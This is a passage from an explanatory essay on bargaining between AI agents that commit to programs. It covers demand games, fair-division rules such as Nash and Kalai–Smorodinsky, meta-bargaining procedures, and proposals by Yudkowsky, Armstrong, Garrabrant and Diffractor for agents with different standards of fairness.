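Many people who think about advanced AI find such clashes implausible because they expect two very capable agents to foresee them and settle on something fair. In one version of this argument, each agent demands a fair share and is more likely to reject a demand the more unfair it is. In the pie game, a program could demand 50 but accept a demand of 60 with probability just under 5/6, and a demand of 90 with probability just under 5/9. An opponent that demanded more than 50 would then average slightly less than 50, so the gamble described earlier would no longer be worthwhile.

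According to DiGiovanni's 2023 post, this proposal rules out clashes if the other player chooses his program as a best reply to it. But player 1 does not choose her program as a reply to his, because she does not want to be exploited, and he may be just as unwilling to adapt to hers. If he has already committed to 90, believing that most people yield, her policy does not deter him, and they clash four times in nine.

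Alternatively, practically all capable agents might adopt the policy independently. When agents commit before they can communicate, this seems to require that they reason in the same way and know that they do. The clearest case is an agent facing an exact copy of itself. If player 1 is sure that player 2 will match her demand, she should demand 50, because anything higher leads to a clash and anything lower wastes units.

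Demanding 90 can again be worth the risk if player 1 is not sure enough that player 2 reasons exactly as she does. Suppose she thinks he does with probability s, and that otherwise his program will yield. Demanding 90 then brings her 90(1 − s) on average, which is more than 50 if s is below 4/9.

DiGiovanni doubts that more intelligent agents will converge on the same way of bargaining, because the best way depends on whom they bargain with. An AI that has mostly dealt with agents that yield will learn to demand a lot, while one that has mostly dealt with agents that insist on half will learn to ask for half. Even two agents that accept the same theory of rational choice may model the situation differently or attend to different evidence. Macé and colleagues add that an AI could become very capable in other respects without becoming good at avoiding failed negotiations.

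Making the agents updateless is another possible remedy, but a partial one. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its situation. It has less need to commit early, because it can still act later on what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. This helps prevent hasty commitments that overlook a good compromise. But if two updateless agents both disregard what they learn about each other's demands, they are in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to drive straight if it expects the other to swerve, and their initial expectations may differ.

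The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that agents could keep a small overlap between their commitments from becoming a disaster.

A reader's comment beneath DiGiovanni's model shows how that might work. Suppose both sides are committed to taking 51 units of the pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with x, then

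x = 49 − (51 − x)/2,

which gives x = 47. The players lose 6 units between them instead of 100. Both sides must have adopted compatible penalties beforehand, however, and the loss stays small only if their demands were close to begin with.

DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that very aggressive demands will not be the norm, because a wider range of agents accepts fair ones. But DiGiovanni disputes that capability guarantees they will avoid conflict. Even if every agent resolved to demand no more than a fair share, they would still clash if their ideas of a fair share were incompatible.

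## If each agent submits a fair-division rule, which rule prevails?

When every unit of the pie is worth the same to both players, most people would call (50, 50) the fair split. The fair split is less clear when the units matter more to one player than to the other. Economists have proposed many fair-division rules, or bargaining solutions, for such cases, each of which picks one split for every bargaining problem.

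A program can apply a fair-division rule to the two players' payoffs and demand whatever the rule awards its own player. If both programs use the same efficient rule, their demands are always compatible and leave nothing unclaimed, even in a problem that neither author foresaw. The players then need to agree only on a rule, not on a division for each new problem.

### Four rules for one pie

So far a player's payoff has been the number of units received. Now suppose that this is still true of player 1, but that player 2 values money by its square root. He cares more about the first units than about later ones, and getting 25 units for certain is as good for him as tossing a coin for the whole pie. To compare the rules, scale each player's value of the whole pie to 1. If player 1 gets a fraction s of the pie, the payoffs are

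u₁ = s and u₂ = √(1 − s).

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the same payoffs to the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff. We let the players demand fractions of a unit to keep the arithmetic simple.

The Nash rule always picks the Nash solution, the split with the largest product of gains. Here that product is s√(1 − s), which is largest at s = 2/3, so player 1 gets 66.7 units. Nash proved in 1950 that no other rule has all four of these properties:

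- Efficiency: the rule always picks an efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant doesn't change the split.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable, but not the one that the rule picked, the rule still picks it.

The square-root pie shows how the proof works. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 3/2 and player 2's by √3 makes the Nash split worth 1 to each player, and no split gives them more than 2 in total. Now suppose the players face a larger problem, in which they can reach any pair of payoffs that adds up to at most 2. This problem is the same for both players, so an efficient and symmetric rule must pick (1, 1). That outcome is also available in the smaller, rescaled problem, so contraction independence requires the rule to pick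 it there too. By scale invariance, the rule must then pick the Nash split in the original problem, where player 1 gets 66.7 units.

Contraction independence is the controversial property. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected it in 1975 and defended a different rule, which gives both players the same fraction of their aspirations. A player's aspiration is the most that the player could get without leaving the other worse off than in disagreement. Either player could get the whole pie, so both aspirations are 1. The rule therefore picks the split where s = √(1 − s). Player 1 gets 61.8 units, and both players get a payoff of 0.618.

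The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies individual monotonicity in place of contraction independence. When new agreements become available and the other player's aspiration stays the same, a player never loses. The Nash rule violates this. Suppose the players can reach the payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery over them. The Nash rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes available, the Nash rule picks it, and player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead gives both players about 0.77.

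The egalitarian rule gives both players the same gain in payoff. When both payoffs are scaled to 1, it picks the same split as Kalai–Smorodinsky, but this match depends on the scaling. In the original units, player 1's payoff runs from 0 to 100 and player 2's from 0 to 10, and the egalitarian rule gives player 1 only 9.5 units. The rule treats the two players' payoffs as directly comparable. But it satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity than Kalai–Smorodinsky does, since neither player ever loses when more agreements become available.

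Maximising the sum of the payoffs also requires comparing them. The scaled sum s + √(1 − s) is largest at s = 3/4, so player 1 gets 75 units. Without the scaling she would get 99.75. If both players value every unit equally, the rule doesn't pick a single split, because all divisions of the whole pie have the same sum.

A program might also ignore payoffs and split the money equally. Strictly speaking, this isn't a bargaining solution, because a bargaining solution depends only on the payoffs the players can reach. Two negotiations with the same possible payoffs therefore get the same solution even if they differ in other ways, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this.

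| Rule | Player 1's units | Player 2's units |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of scaled payoffs | 75 | 25 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian, scaled payoffs | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| Equal money | 50 | 50 |

Other rules choose divisions that fall between these. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) discusses a rule that picks the split where a straight line from the disagreement point divides the set of possible payoffs into two equal areas. Under this rule, player 1 gets 64.5 units of the square-root pie. The continuous Raiffa rule raises the players' payoffs in tiny steps, each in proportion to the most they could still gain, and gives her 65.4 units.

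Steinerberger measures how far apart two rules' payoff pairs can be when each player's maximum payoff is scaled to 1. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky are never more than about 0.37 apart. In the worst case, Nash gives (0.5, 1) and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives (0.67, 0.67). The sum rule can be 0.71 away from either, because it may give nearly everything to one player for a negligible increase in the total. On the square-root pie, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky are 0.06 apart.

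### Choosing a rule is still making a demand

Even a small difference is enough for a clash. If player 1's program uses Nash and player 2's uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand 66.7 and 38.2. The demands total 104.9, and both players get nothing. If the programs use the rules the other way round, the demands total 95.1 and 4.9 units go to waste. In units of the pie, the players face this choice:

| | Player 2: Nash | Player 2: Kalai–Smorodinsky |
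|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Nash | 66.7, 33.3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8, 33.3 | 61.8, 38.2 |

This is the demand game with two demands for each player. Both players using the Nash rule is one equilibrium, which player 1 prefers, and both using the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is another, which player 2 prefers. Each player has a respectable argument for the rule that gives them more.

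The same rule has to cover many problems, and a player who gains from Nash in one may lose from it in another. A player who expected to be on either side equally often might care less about which rule prevails. But if player 1 is usually less averse to risk, she will usually prefer Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky in problems like this one.

### Van Damme's procedure

A small branch of economics called meta-bargaining studies what happens when the players disagree about the rule itself. It began with van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. In van Damme's game each player names a rule, and a fixed procedure then reconciles the two:

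1. Apply both rules to the problem. Each player demands what his or her own rule awards.
2. If the demands are compatible, the players get them.
3. If not, remove every outcome that gives a player more than that player has just demanded.
4. Apply both rules to the smaller problem, and repeat.

On the square-root pie, suppose player 1 names Nash and player 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky. Their demands are worth 0.667 to her and 0.618 to him, and these amounts become the caps. Contraction independence keeps the Nash rule where it was, because the Nash split is still available under the caps. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves, because the caps are now the players' aspirations. Its new split satisfies

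s / 0.667 = √(1 − s) / 0.618,

which gives s ≈ 0.644. Player 1's share under player 2's own rule has risen from 61.8 to 64.4 units, so he now demands 35.6. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

| Caps applied | Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.7 | 38.2 | 104.9 |
| once | 66.7 | 35.6 | 102.3 |
| twice | 66.7 | 34.4 | 101.1 |
| three times | 66.7 | 33.9 | 100.5 |

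The excess roughly halves each time, and in the limit the players get the Nash split. Under van Damme's procedure, the clash in the upper right corner of the earlier table therefore yields (66.7, 33.3). Player 1 now gets 66.7 by naming Nash and 61.8 by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky, whichever of the two rules player 2 names, so both naming Kalai–Smorodinsky is no longer an equilibrium.

Player 2 gets 33.3 against the Nash rule whichever rule he names, so in this problem he loses nothing by sticking to Kalai–Smorodinsky. But van Damme proved that, among the admissible rules, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium choice for both players in every bargaining problem. Some problems also have other equilibria. For instance, if both players value money linearly, every admissible rule picks (50, 50), so the choice of rule makes no difference.

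Admissible rules must be efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive. Risk sensitivity means that a player is never worse off when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both qualify, and they give player 1 more than half of the square-root pie because player 2 is risk-averse.

Van Damme's theorem doesn't cover the egalitarian rule, which is not scale invariant, or the scaled sum rule, which is not risk sensitive. To see why the scaled sum rule fails, suppose two players divide 100 units, and player 1 values each unit equally up to 90 and has no use for more. If player 2 values every unit equally, the scaled sum is largest when she gets 90 and he gets 10. If his utility is instead the square root of the amount he receives, he gets about 20, so she loses about 10 units because he became more averse to risk.

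Symmetry is the restriction that matters most for programs, because it excludes a rule that awards player 1 everything. If she could submit that rule while player 2 submitted Kalai–Smorodinsky, she would keep demanding 100, while his demand would fall from 38.2 to 22.8, then to 16.1, and eventually towards zero. If he submitted Nash instead, the procedure would never reconcile their demands, which would stay at 100 for her and 33.3 for him.

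Van Damme's theorem holds for his game, but the game favours one side of the old controversy over contraction independence. This property requires a rule to keep its chosen division when other outcomes are removed. Each round of the game removes outcomes but leaves the Nash split available, so the Nash rule keeps choosing it. Player 2's rule lacks the property, and his demand changes. Somebody who rejects contraction independence as a standard of fairness has little reason to accept a procedure that rewards it.

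### Other procedures, other winners

Youngsub Chun altered van Damme's procedure and got the opposite result. Under Chun's version, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is an equilibrium choice in every problem. On the square-root pie, that rule would give 61.8 units to player 1.

Neither van Damme's procedure nor Chun's is always efficient. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) showed this for van Damme's. On the square-root pie, for example, if player 1 names Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 names Nash, they demand 61.8 and 33.3. These demands are compatible, so the procedure stops with 4.9 units unclaimed. Naeve-Steinweg modified the procedure so that nothing is wasted and van Damme's conclusion still holds. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (Naeve-Steinweg, 2003) made a similar change to Chun's procedure, with Kalai–Smorodinsky remaining the only winner.

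Once repaired, van Damme's procedure still selects Nash and Chun's still selects Kalai–Smorodinsky, so a defect in either one doesn't explain why they select different rules. In an earlier paper, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (1997), Naeve-Steinweg also changed Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian rule survives.

*The Averaging Mechanism* (1997), by the same author, describes a procedure with a different outcome. Each player's best choice, whatever the other does, is to name the rule that gives them everything. The result is nevertheless a moderate split that neither rule would have picked. It is the discrete Raiffa solution, which takes the midpoint between the two players' favourite outcomes, treats it as the new disagreement point, and repeats. On the square-root pie, the payoffs go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.625, 0.604) and settle near (0.630, 0.608), so player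 1 gets 63 units.

Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, constructs a game that supports the Nash rule for any number of players while letting them name any rule. This answers the complaint that van Damme excluded the awkward rules in advance. However, Trockel's game has its own fixed procedure, and the result requires players to be playing that game rather than Chun's.

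### When the winner depends on whether claims can change

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, get both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky from a single mechanism by changing one feature. The players don't name rules. They bargain in four stages:

1. Each player claims a payoff.
2. Each names a resistance probability, the chance that talks will break down if the other side refuses to compromise.
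3. The player who named the lower probability leads and proposes a compromise.
4. The other player accepts it or insists on their own original claim. Insisting succeeds unless the talks break down, which they do with the probability that the leader named.

What varies is how far a player can retreat from the original claim when proposing a compromise. Suppose first that no retreat is possible, so the leader can propose only one of the two claims. On the square-root pie, player 1 claims 75 units and player 2 claims 38.2. If she accepts his claim, she gets 0.618 for certain. Insisting on 0.75 is worth the risk to her only if the chance of a breakdown is below

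1 − 0.618/0.75 ≈ 17.6%.

He would get 0.5 by accepting her claim, so he will insist on 0.618 as long as the chance of breakdown is below 1 − 0.5/0.618 ≈ 19.1%. If he names 18%, she gives way. If she undercuts him by naming 17%, she gets to lead, but he would reject her claim at that risk, so she does better to propose the division he wants.

The player who can tolerate more risk wins, and this is always the player whose claim has the larger product of payoffs. Here player 2 wins, with a product of 0.382 against player 1's 0.375. Player 1 could have won by claiming 66.7 units, which gives the largest possible product, 0.385. Either player can therefore secure the Nash payoff by claiming it, so the outcome is the Nash split. This reasoning goes back to the economists Frederik Zeuthen and John Harsanyi.

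Now suppose players can retreat as far as they like. A high claim no longer prevents a deal, so both claim the whole pie and compete over the resistance probabilities. In equilibrium both name 38.2%. Whoever leads must then offer the other a payoff of 0.618, because the other could get 1 − 0.382 = 0.618 on average by insisting on the whole pie. The result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. If player 1 named 30%, she would lead, but she would have to offer player 2 a payoff of 0.7, or 49 units, and keep only 51. If she named 45%, player 2 would lead and offer her the same 61.8 units.

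With suitable limits on retreating, the mechanism can produce every efficient split between these two, from 61.8 to 66.7 units for player 1. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn assume that the players cannot influence these limits. Their examples include a negotiator with a narrow mandate from a principal, and people who hate making concessions. They also find that, under certain conditions, having more room to revise claims never leaves a negotiator worse off.

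The author of a program sets the limits on how far the program can retreat. Each author will choose those limits with the split in mind, and there is no reason in the mechanism itself to expect the two authors to choose limits from the same version of the mechanism.

### Who chooses the procedure?

All of these theorems assume that somebody has fixed a procedure and will carry it out, but nobody has done so in the program game. Player 1 would like both programs to follow van Damme's procedure, which leads to the Nash solution and gives her 66.7 units. Player 2 would prefer Chun's procedure, which leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and gives him 38.2. If each program calculates its demand assuming that its own author's procedure applies, the demands total 104.9, as they did when the programs contained only rules.

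The agents could add a procedure for choosing between procedures. But they can calculate which split each candidate leads to, so they will disagree about that too, and about any procedure for settling the new disagreement. Proposing a higher-level procedure is still a demand for a particular split, though one that is harder to recognise.

Readable code doesn't settle which rule prevails either, although it does solve the problem of enforcement. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, recalls Nash's remark that bargainers need "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Matching programs can do without this umpire, but they enforce Chun's procedure as readily as van Damme's.

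Serrano describes a mechanism that economists had long known and regarded as trivial. If all the players name the same outcome from a given solution, they get that outcome, and otherwise they get something bad. This works for every solution, so we learn nothing about a particular solution from the fact that it works. The matching program is almost exactly this mechanism, so it gives no reason to prefer the Nash solution to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

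A program that reconciles the two rules on its own can be exploited. Suppose player 2's program reads player 1's rule, applies van Damme's procedure and lowers its own demand accordingly. This avoids the clash if player 1 submits an honest Nash program. But no referee checks that player 1's rule is admissible, so her best reply is the rule that awards her nearly everything. Player 2's program could reconcile only with symmetric rules, but then its author has to decide which rules to accept, and player 1's author may have chosen different ones.

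### When the regress stops

An outside institution can settle which procedure applies before the programs meet. Suppose two companies bargain through a marketplace that accepts only symmetric, efficient, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive rules and applies van Damme's procedure itself. His theorem then applies, and both companies can safely submit the Nash rule. A company that expects to lose from the Nash rule still has a reason to lobby the marketplace for Chun's procedure, or to trade elsewhere.

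The regress also stops when the competing rules pick the same division for the problem at hand. If both players value every unit equally, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and every other symmetric and efficient rule pick (50, 50), so it doesn't matter which rule or procedure the programs contain.

This case may be more common than it seems, because a player's payoffs are hard for others to check. Player 2 gets only 33.3 units under Nash because his program states that he values money by its square root. If it stated that he values every unit equally, he would get 50. Under both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, as Kıbrıs explains, a player gains by appearing less averse to risk. When the players divide a single good by the Nash rule, each does best to declare the least risk-averse payoffs that would be believed, and the outcome is equal division. Reading the source code doesn't expose the lie, since the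 code shows which payoffs the program uses and not what its owner feels. The rules then give the same division, but only because the programs omit the information that made the rules differ.

Shared expectations can stop the regress without any institution. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents that cannot communicate but cooperate because they expect others who reason similarly to act similarly. It argues that the most plausible bargaining rules have probably been discovered already, and that other such agents are more likely to find a rule that economists know. A program's author who has to guess what a stranger's program contains would therefore do better to choose a well-known rule than to invent one.

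That narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, since the same work singles out both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky as popular suggestions. Each has some support as the natural guess. According to Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, applied economists commonly assume that bargaining leads to the Nash solution or a generalisation of it. Steinerberger cites experiments in which people preferred something closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky. A programmer who learned bargaining from textbooks and one who learned it from watching people could each make a sensible guess and still choose different rules.

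A society might instead settle on whichever rule is easiest to uphold. Tatur's *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems* studies people who can depart from a social norm at a cost. Depending on assumptions about the technology, the norm that is easiest to sustain may be the Nash split, the Kalai–Smorodinsky split or an equal division of the money. So two programs from the same society may already share a customary rule. If they come from societies with different customs, each will bring a rule that worked well in its own society.

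The regress continues when the authors write their programs separately, the players' payoffs differ in a way that both programs acknowledge, and neither an institution nor a shared custom has settled the procedure. The leading rules tend to land close together, but this makes little difference. In the demand game, two programs that are 4.9 units apart lose as much as two that each demand the whole pie, unless their authors have allowed for a partial deal that doesn't require a shared standard of fairness.

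## What happens when the agents keep different standards of fairness?

Suppose player 1 considers (60, 40) fair, player 2 considers (45, 55) fair, and neither will adopt the other's standard. They may apply different formal rules or just have different customs. If each demands their own fair share, the demands add up to 115 and both get nothing. If player 1 gives in, she gets 45, but anyone who can read her program then has a reason to adopt a standard that favours them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the task as resisting exploitation without letting cooperation break down, and notes that the problem can arise even when everyone's payoffs are transparent.

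### A worse deal for both sides

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that know each other's source code. In each round, both agents get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Their totals are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

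An opponent might offer to cooperate in only three of the four rounds, for a result of (9, 14). The agent's 9 is better than 8, but an agent known to accept such an offer will never get a better one, so Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse.

Suppose the opponent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. The first agent would reward a skewed standard by accepting that deal, but not by accepting (10, 11), because the opponent would then get 11 when it could have had 12 by agreeing to the equal deal. The opponent can accept (10, 11) too, because the first agent gets only 10 when, by the opponent's standard, it should have got 11. Both agents also get more than 8.

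The principle is that an agent should accept a deal it considers unfair to itself only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of acceptable deals, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), each worse for both sides than the one before. The list should stop well short of the disagreement outcome, and it must not depend on who the opponent is, because opponents could then gain by misrepresenting what they think is fair.

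On the pie, which the players can now divide into fractions of a unit, the list becomes a sliding limit. Player 1 lets player 2 have at most 40, less a tenth of a unit for every unit by which her own share falls short of 60. Player 2 lets her have at most 45, less a tenth of a unit for every unit by which his share falls short of 55. If they end up with x and y, then

x = 45 − (55 − y)/10 and y = 40 − (60 − x)/10,

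which gives about (43.3, 38.3). They lose 18.3 units between them instead of 100.

But the penalty deters unfair demands only if the agent making them loses something. Yudkowsky imagines a seller who accepts an unfairly low price but sells the buyer only half the paperclips he wants. If another seller makes the same offer, the buyer loses nothing, because he can get the other half there at the same low price.

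### Armstrong's variant

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, proposed a version without the penalty. Each player receives the share that the other thinks is fair for them. Player 2 thinks player 1 should get 45, and player 1 thinks player 2 should get 40, so the outcome is (45, 40) and 15 units are lost.

Each player gets the smaller of the two shares that the standards assign them. Applying the same construction to every efficient outcome, rather than just two, gives the Pareto meet minimum, which matters for renegotiation between programs.

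Another commenter suggested the random refusal of unfair offers described earlier, which a commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* calls the typical method. If player 2 insists on (45, 55), player 1 could accept with probability 40/55, or about 73%. Player 2 would then average 40, just as under Armstrong's variant, but player 1 would average only 32.7 instead of 45. Random refusal has the advantage that player 1 can do it alone, whereas (45, 40) requires player 2's program to accept 40 instead of 55.

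Armstrong pointed out that the players could still negotiate over the lost units, each offering to move towards the middle if the other does, but that this would create an opportunity for blackmail. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to both players' strategies that leave neither worse off. They avoid part of this difficulty because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, they don't require the players to agree on what is fair.

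### Which pairs of standards are stable?

The 2013 discussion treats incentives informally, but it is easy to turn both proposals into program games. For Armstrong's variant, suppose player 1 submits this:

```
Fair split: (60, 40).
IF the other program's text is identical apart from its first line
THEN demand the smaller of the two shares that
     the two fair splits give the player who submitted this copy
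ELSE demand 100.
```

Player 2 submits the same text with (45, 55) in the first line. The programs demand 45 and 40. A player who changes anything below the first line gets 0, so only the choice of standard needs checking.

Player 1 gets 45 whether she writes (60, 40), (45, 55) or (100, 0), because she receives the smaller of her own claim and the 45 that player 2's standard allows her. Her standard affects only player 2's payoff unless she claims less than 45, which lowers her own. So every pair of standards is an equilibrium as long as the two players' claims for themselves add up to at least 100.

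With whole-number standards there are 5,151 such pairs, and each leads to a different split. These are exactly the splits that matching programs can sustain, including wasteful ones. If both players claim 70, each gets 30, and if both claim the whole pie, each gets nothing. In both cases, neither player can gain by changing their standard.

Yudkowsky's penalty removes most of these equilibria. Replace the third instruction with the sliding limits from the equations above, and let a be the amount player 1 claims for herself. Against player 2's standard of (45, 55), any claim of 45 or more that still leads to a deal brings her

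50 − a/9.

Each additional unit she claims lowers her payoff by a ninth of a unit, so her best reply is to adopt player 2's standard and claim 45. Likewise, his best reply is to adopt her standard. A pair of standards is therefore stable only if the two are the same, or if both players claim everything and get nothing.

But any shared standard is an equilibrium. If both write (60, 40), neither gains by changing its own standard, and the same is true of (45, 55) or (99, 1). The 101 shared standards and one ruinous pair are the same 102 equilibria as in the plain demand game. Agents choosing a standard under Yudkowsky's rule therefore face the same problem as in the demand game, but they lose much less when their choices clash.

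In Yudkowsky's view, the penalty gives players an incentive to be fair and to follow what he calls the "Galactic Schelling Point" (a Schelling point is a focal point), but the incentive is to use whatever standard the others use. He openly assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and asks how to apply it, hoping that a good way to do so would reveal something about the definition. One commenter was sure that the Schelling point is the Nash solution, as the only reasonable choice that doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has that property.

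Some procedures with penalties single out one standard. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes a 1995 procedure by Bossert and Tan in which players whose demands clash incur penalties and make new demands. The only equilibrium is for both to aim for the egalitarian solution. As with van Damme's procedure, though, somebody has to impose the procedure that leads to this solution.

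### Is the penalty worth paying?

Armstrong's variant leaves both players better off than Yudkowsky's whenever their claims conflict, and several commenters asked why anybody would want the penalty. The longest reply was that Armstrong's variant can leave a player indifferent to how much the other gets. For example, player 2 could change his standard to (0, 100) and cut player 1's share from 45 to 0 while still getting 40 himself, so he has no incentive either way.

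The commenter imagined agents called pirates, which choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is unaffected. Even a tiny penalty deters a pirate. A mildly spiteful agent, which would give up a little of its own payoff to make the other side lose, requires a larger one. If player 2 claims 56 instead of 55 under a penalty of a tenth, player 1 loses about 1.11 units and he loses 0.11. He will do this only if each unit she loses is worth more than a tenth of a unit to him.

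The same commenter thought that insisting on the penalty looked like "pure blackmail", but worth giving in to because a player loses nothing by complying. On this view, penalties are "training wheels" that agents would reduce towards zero if they trusted each other's algorithms and could exchange them perfectly, ending up with Armstrong's variant. A similar conclusion follows from the incentives, according to another comment. Since penalizing the other player also reduces one's own share, each player would prefer to impose a smaller penalty. In the example above, player 1 would get 43.5 instead of 43.3 if she dropped her penalty while player 2 kept his.

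Yudkowsky's defence depends on not knowing whom you will meet. Suppose most opponents consider (50, 50) fair, but a few are soft and would accept (60, 40). Player 1 gets 50 from everyone if she claims 50. If she claims 60, she gets 60 from the soft opponents and, under Armstrong's variant, still gets 50 from the others. She loses nothing by claiming more, so even one soft opponent in a thousand makes it worthwhile. But when two players who both reason this way meet, they get only 40 each.

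With a penalty of a tenth, the ordinary opponents give her 48.9 when she claims 60. She gains 10 units against a soft opponent and loses about 1.1 against anyone else, so the higher claim pays only if more than 10% of opponents are soft. A steeper penalty raises this threshold but makes honest disagreement more expensive:

| Response to a conflict of standards | Result for (60, 40) against (45, 55) | Units lost | Claiming 60 pays if soft opponents exceed |
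|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Armstrong) | 45, 40 | 15 | 0% |
| Penalty of 1/10 | 43.3, 38.3 | 18.3 | 10% |
| Penalty of 1/2 | 30, 25 | 45 | 50% |
| Flat refusal | 0, 0 | 100 | 83% |

Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger when the players are strangers. Under Armstrong's variant, claiming the whole pie is never worse than any other claim and is sometimes better, so a programmer who knows nothing about the opponent might as well claim everything. If both programmers do this, they get nothing. Armstrong's variant is more attractive when each player already knows that the other's standard is sincere and won't change, because then the penalty only wastes units.

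### Garrabrant's fair sets

Scott Garrabrant turned Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each player has a fair set, which contains all the outcomes that do not exploit that player by that player's own standard. It may include outcomes that exploit others. The procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

If the fair sets are arbitrary, there might be no such outcome. Garrabrant therefore requires that each player have some response that avoids exploitation, whatever the others do. For any behaviour by the others, these responses must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable. They must also not jump abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the fair sets overlap, for any number of players.

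Dividing the pie fits this framework. Let player 1's fair set contain the outcomes that give player 2 at most 40 on average, and let player 2's fair set contain those that give player 1 at most 45 on average. Either player can always avoid exploitation by demanding 100. The procedure leads to (45, 40).

Garrabrant's own example with a penalty is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Each player thinks it fair to defect one time in ten while the other always cooperates, which would give the defector 1.1 on average and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, that player wants the other's payoff to fall below 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. In the best outcome that lies in both players' fair sets, each cooperates about 77% of the time and gets 0.77, compared with 1 each if both always cooperated.

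In another example, player 2 considers any outcome fair as long as he cooperates, while player 1 objects only to cooperating more often than player 2 does. Player 2 then always cooperates, and player 1 may do anything. All of these outcomes are efficient, with payoffs ranging from (1, 1) to (2, −1), and Garrabrant's procedure selects one of them arbitrarily.

The requirement of efficiency is also fragile. A later post in the series adds a spectator to the dilemma who can't do anything but wants the other two to do badly. Any gain for the players is a loss for the spectator, so every outcome is efficient. If each player's only condition is not to cooperate more than the other, even mutual defection meets both that condition and the efficiency requirement. Garrabrant generalises the procedure to deal with such spectators. The fair sets are still inputs, however, so the procedure reconciles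 the players' standards but gives them no reason to hold one over another.

### The ROSE value

In 2022, a pseudonymous researcher called Diffractor tried to find the right standard of fairness, starting from the idea that nobody should profit from threats. The result is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which is designed for players who can pay each other.

With two players, one gets the initiative at random. That player can secure the largest amount left after giving the other just enough to agree. The other player then proposes the plan that maximises their combined payoff and keeps whatever remains after the first player's share. A player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two orders. If one player acquires a button that destroys some of the other's payoff whatever else happens, the values don't change, because pressing it lowers the combined payoff by as much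 as it lowers the amount needed to get the victim to agree. More selective threats, which punish the victim only for certain choices, can still benefit the player who makes them.

Diffractor connects this to Yudkowsky's proposal. Each player could take their own best case as the standard of fairness, which on the ordinary pie means (100, 0) for player 1 and (0, 100) for player 2. If each enforces their standard by blocking the other from getting more than it allows, they end up at (0, 0). They then equally split the gain from cooperating, which gives (50, 50).

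So the ROSE value selects a standard, but it is one more candidate among the fair-division rules. On the square-root pie, with payoffs scaled as before, it gives (5/9, 2/3). This point is halfway along the tangent to the set of possible payoffs there, which runs from (1/9, 1) to (1, 1/3). Player 1 gets 55.6 units, less than under either Kalai–Smorodinsky or Nash. In some bargaining problems several points meet the condition, and Diffractor suggests another round of bargaining to choose among them.

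Player 2 would gladly adopt this standard, but player 1 would still prefer Nash. If each submits their preferred rule, they claim 66.7 and 44.4 units. Under Armstrong's variant, they would get 55.6 and 33.3 and lose the remaining 11.1.

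## How much can renegotiation between programs guarantee?

Players who can't agree on a fair split may still agree that a failed negotiation should do less damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops this idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and oil discovered in the desert between them.

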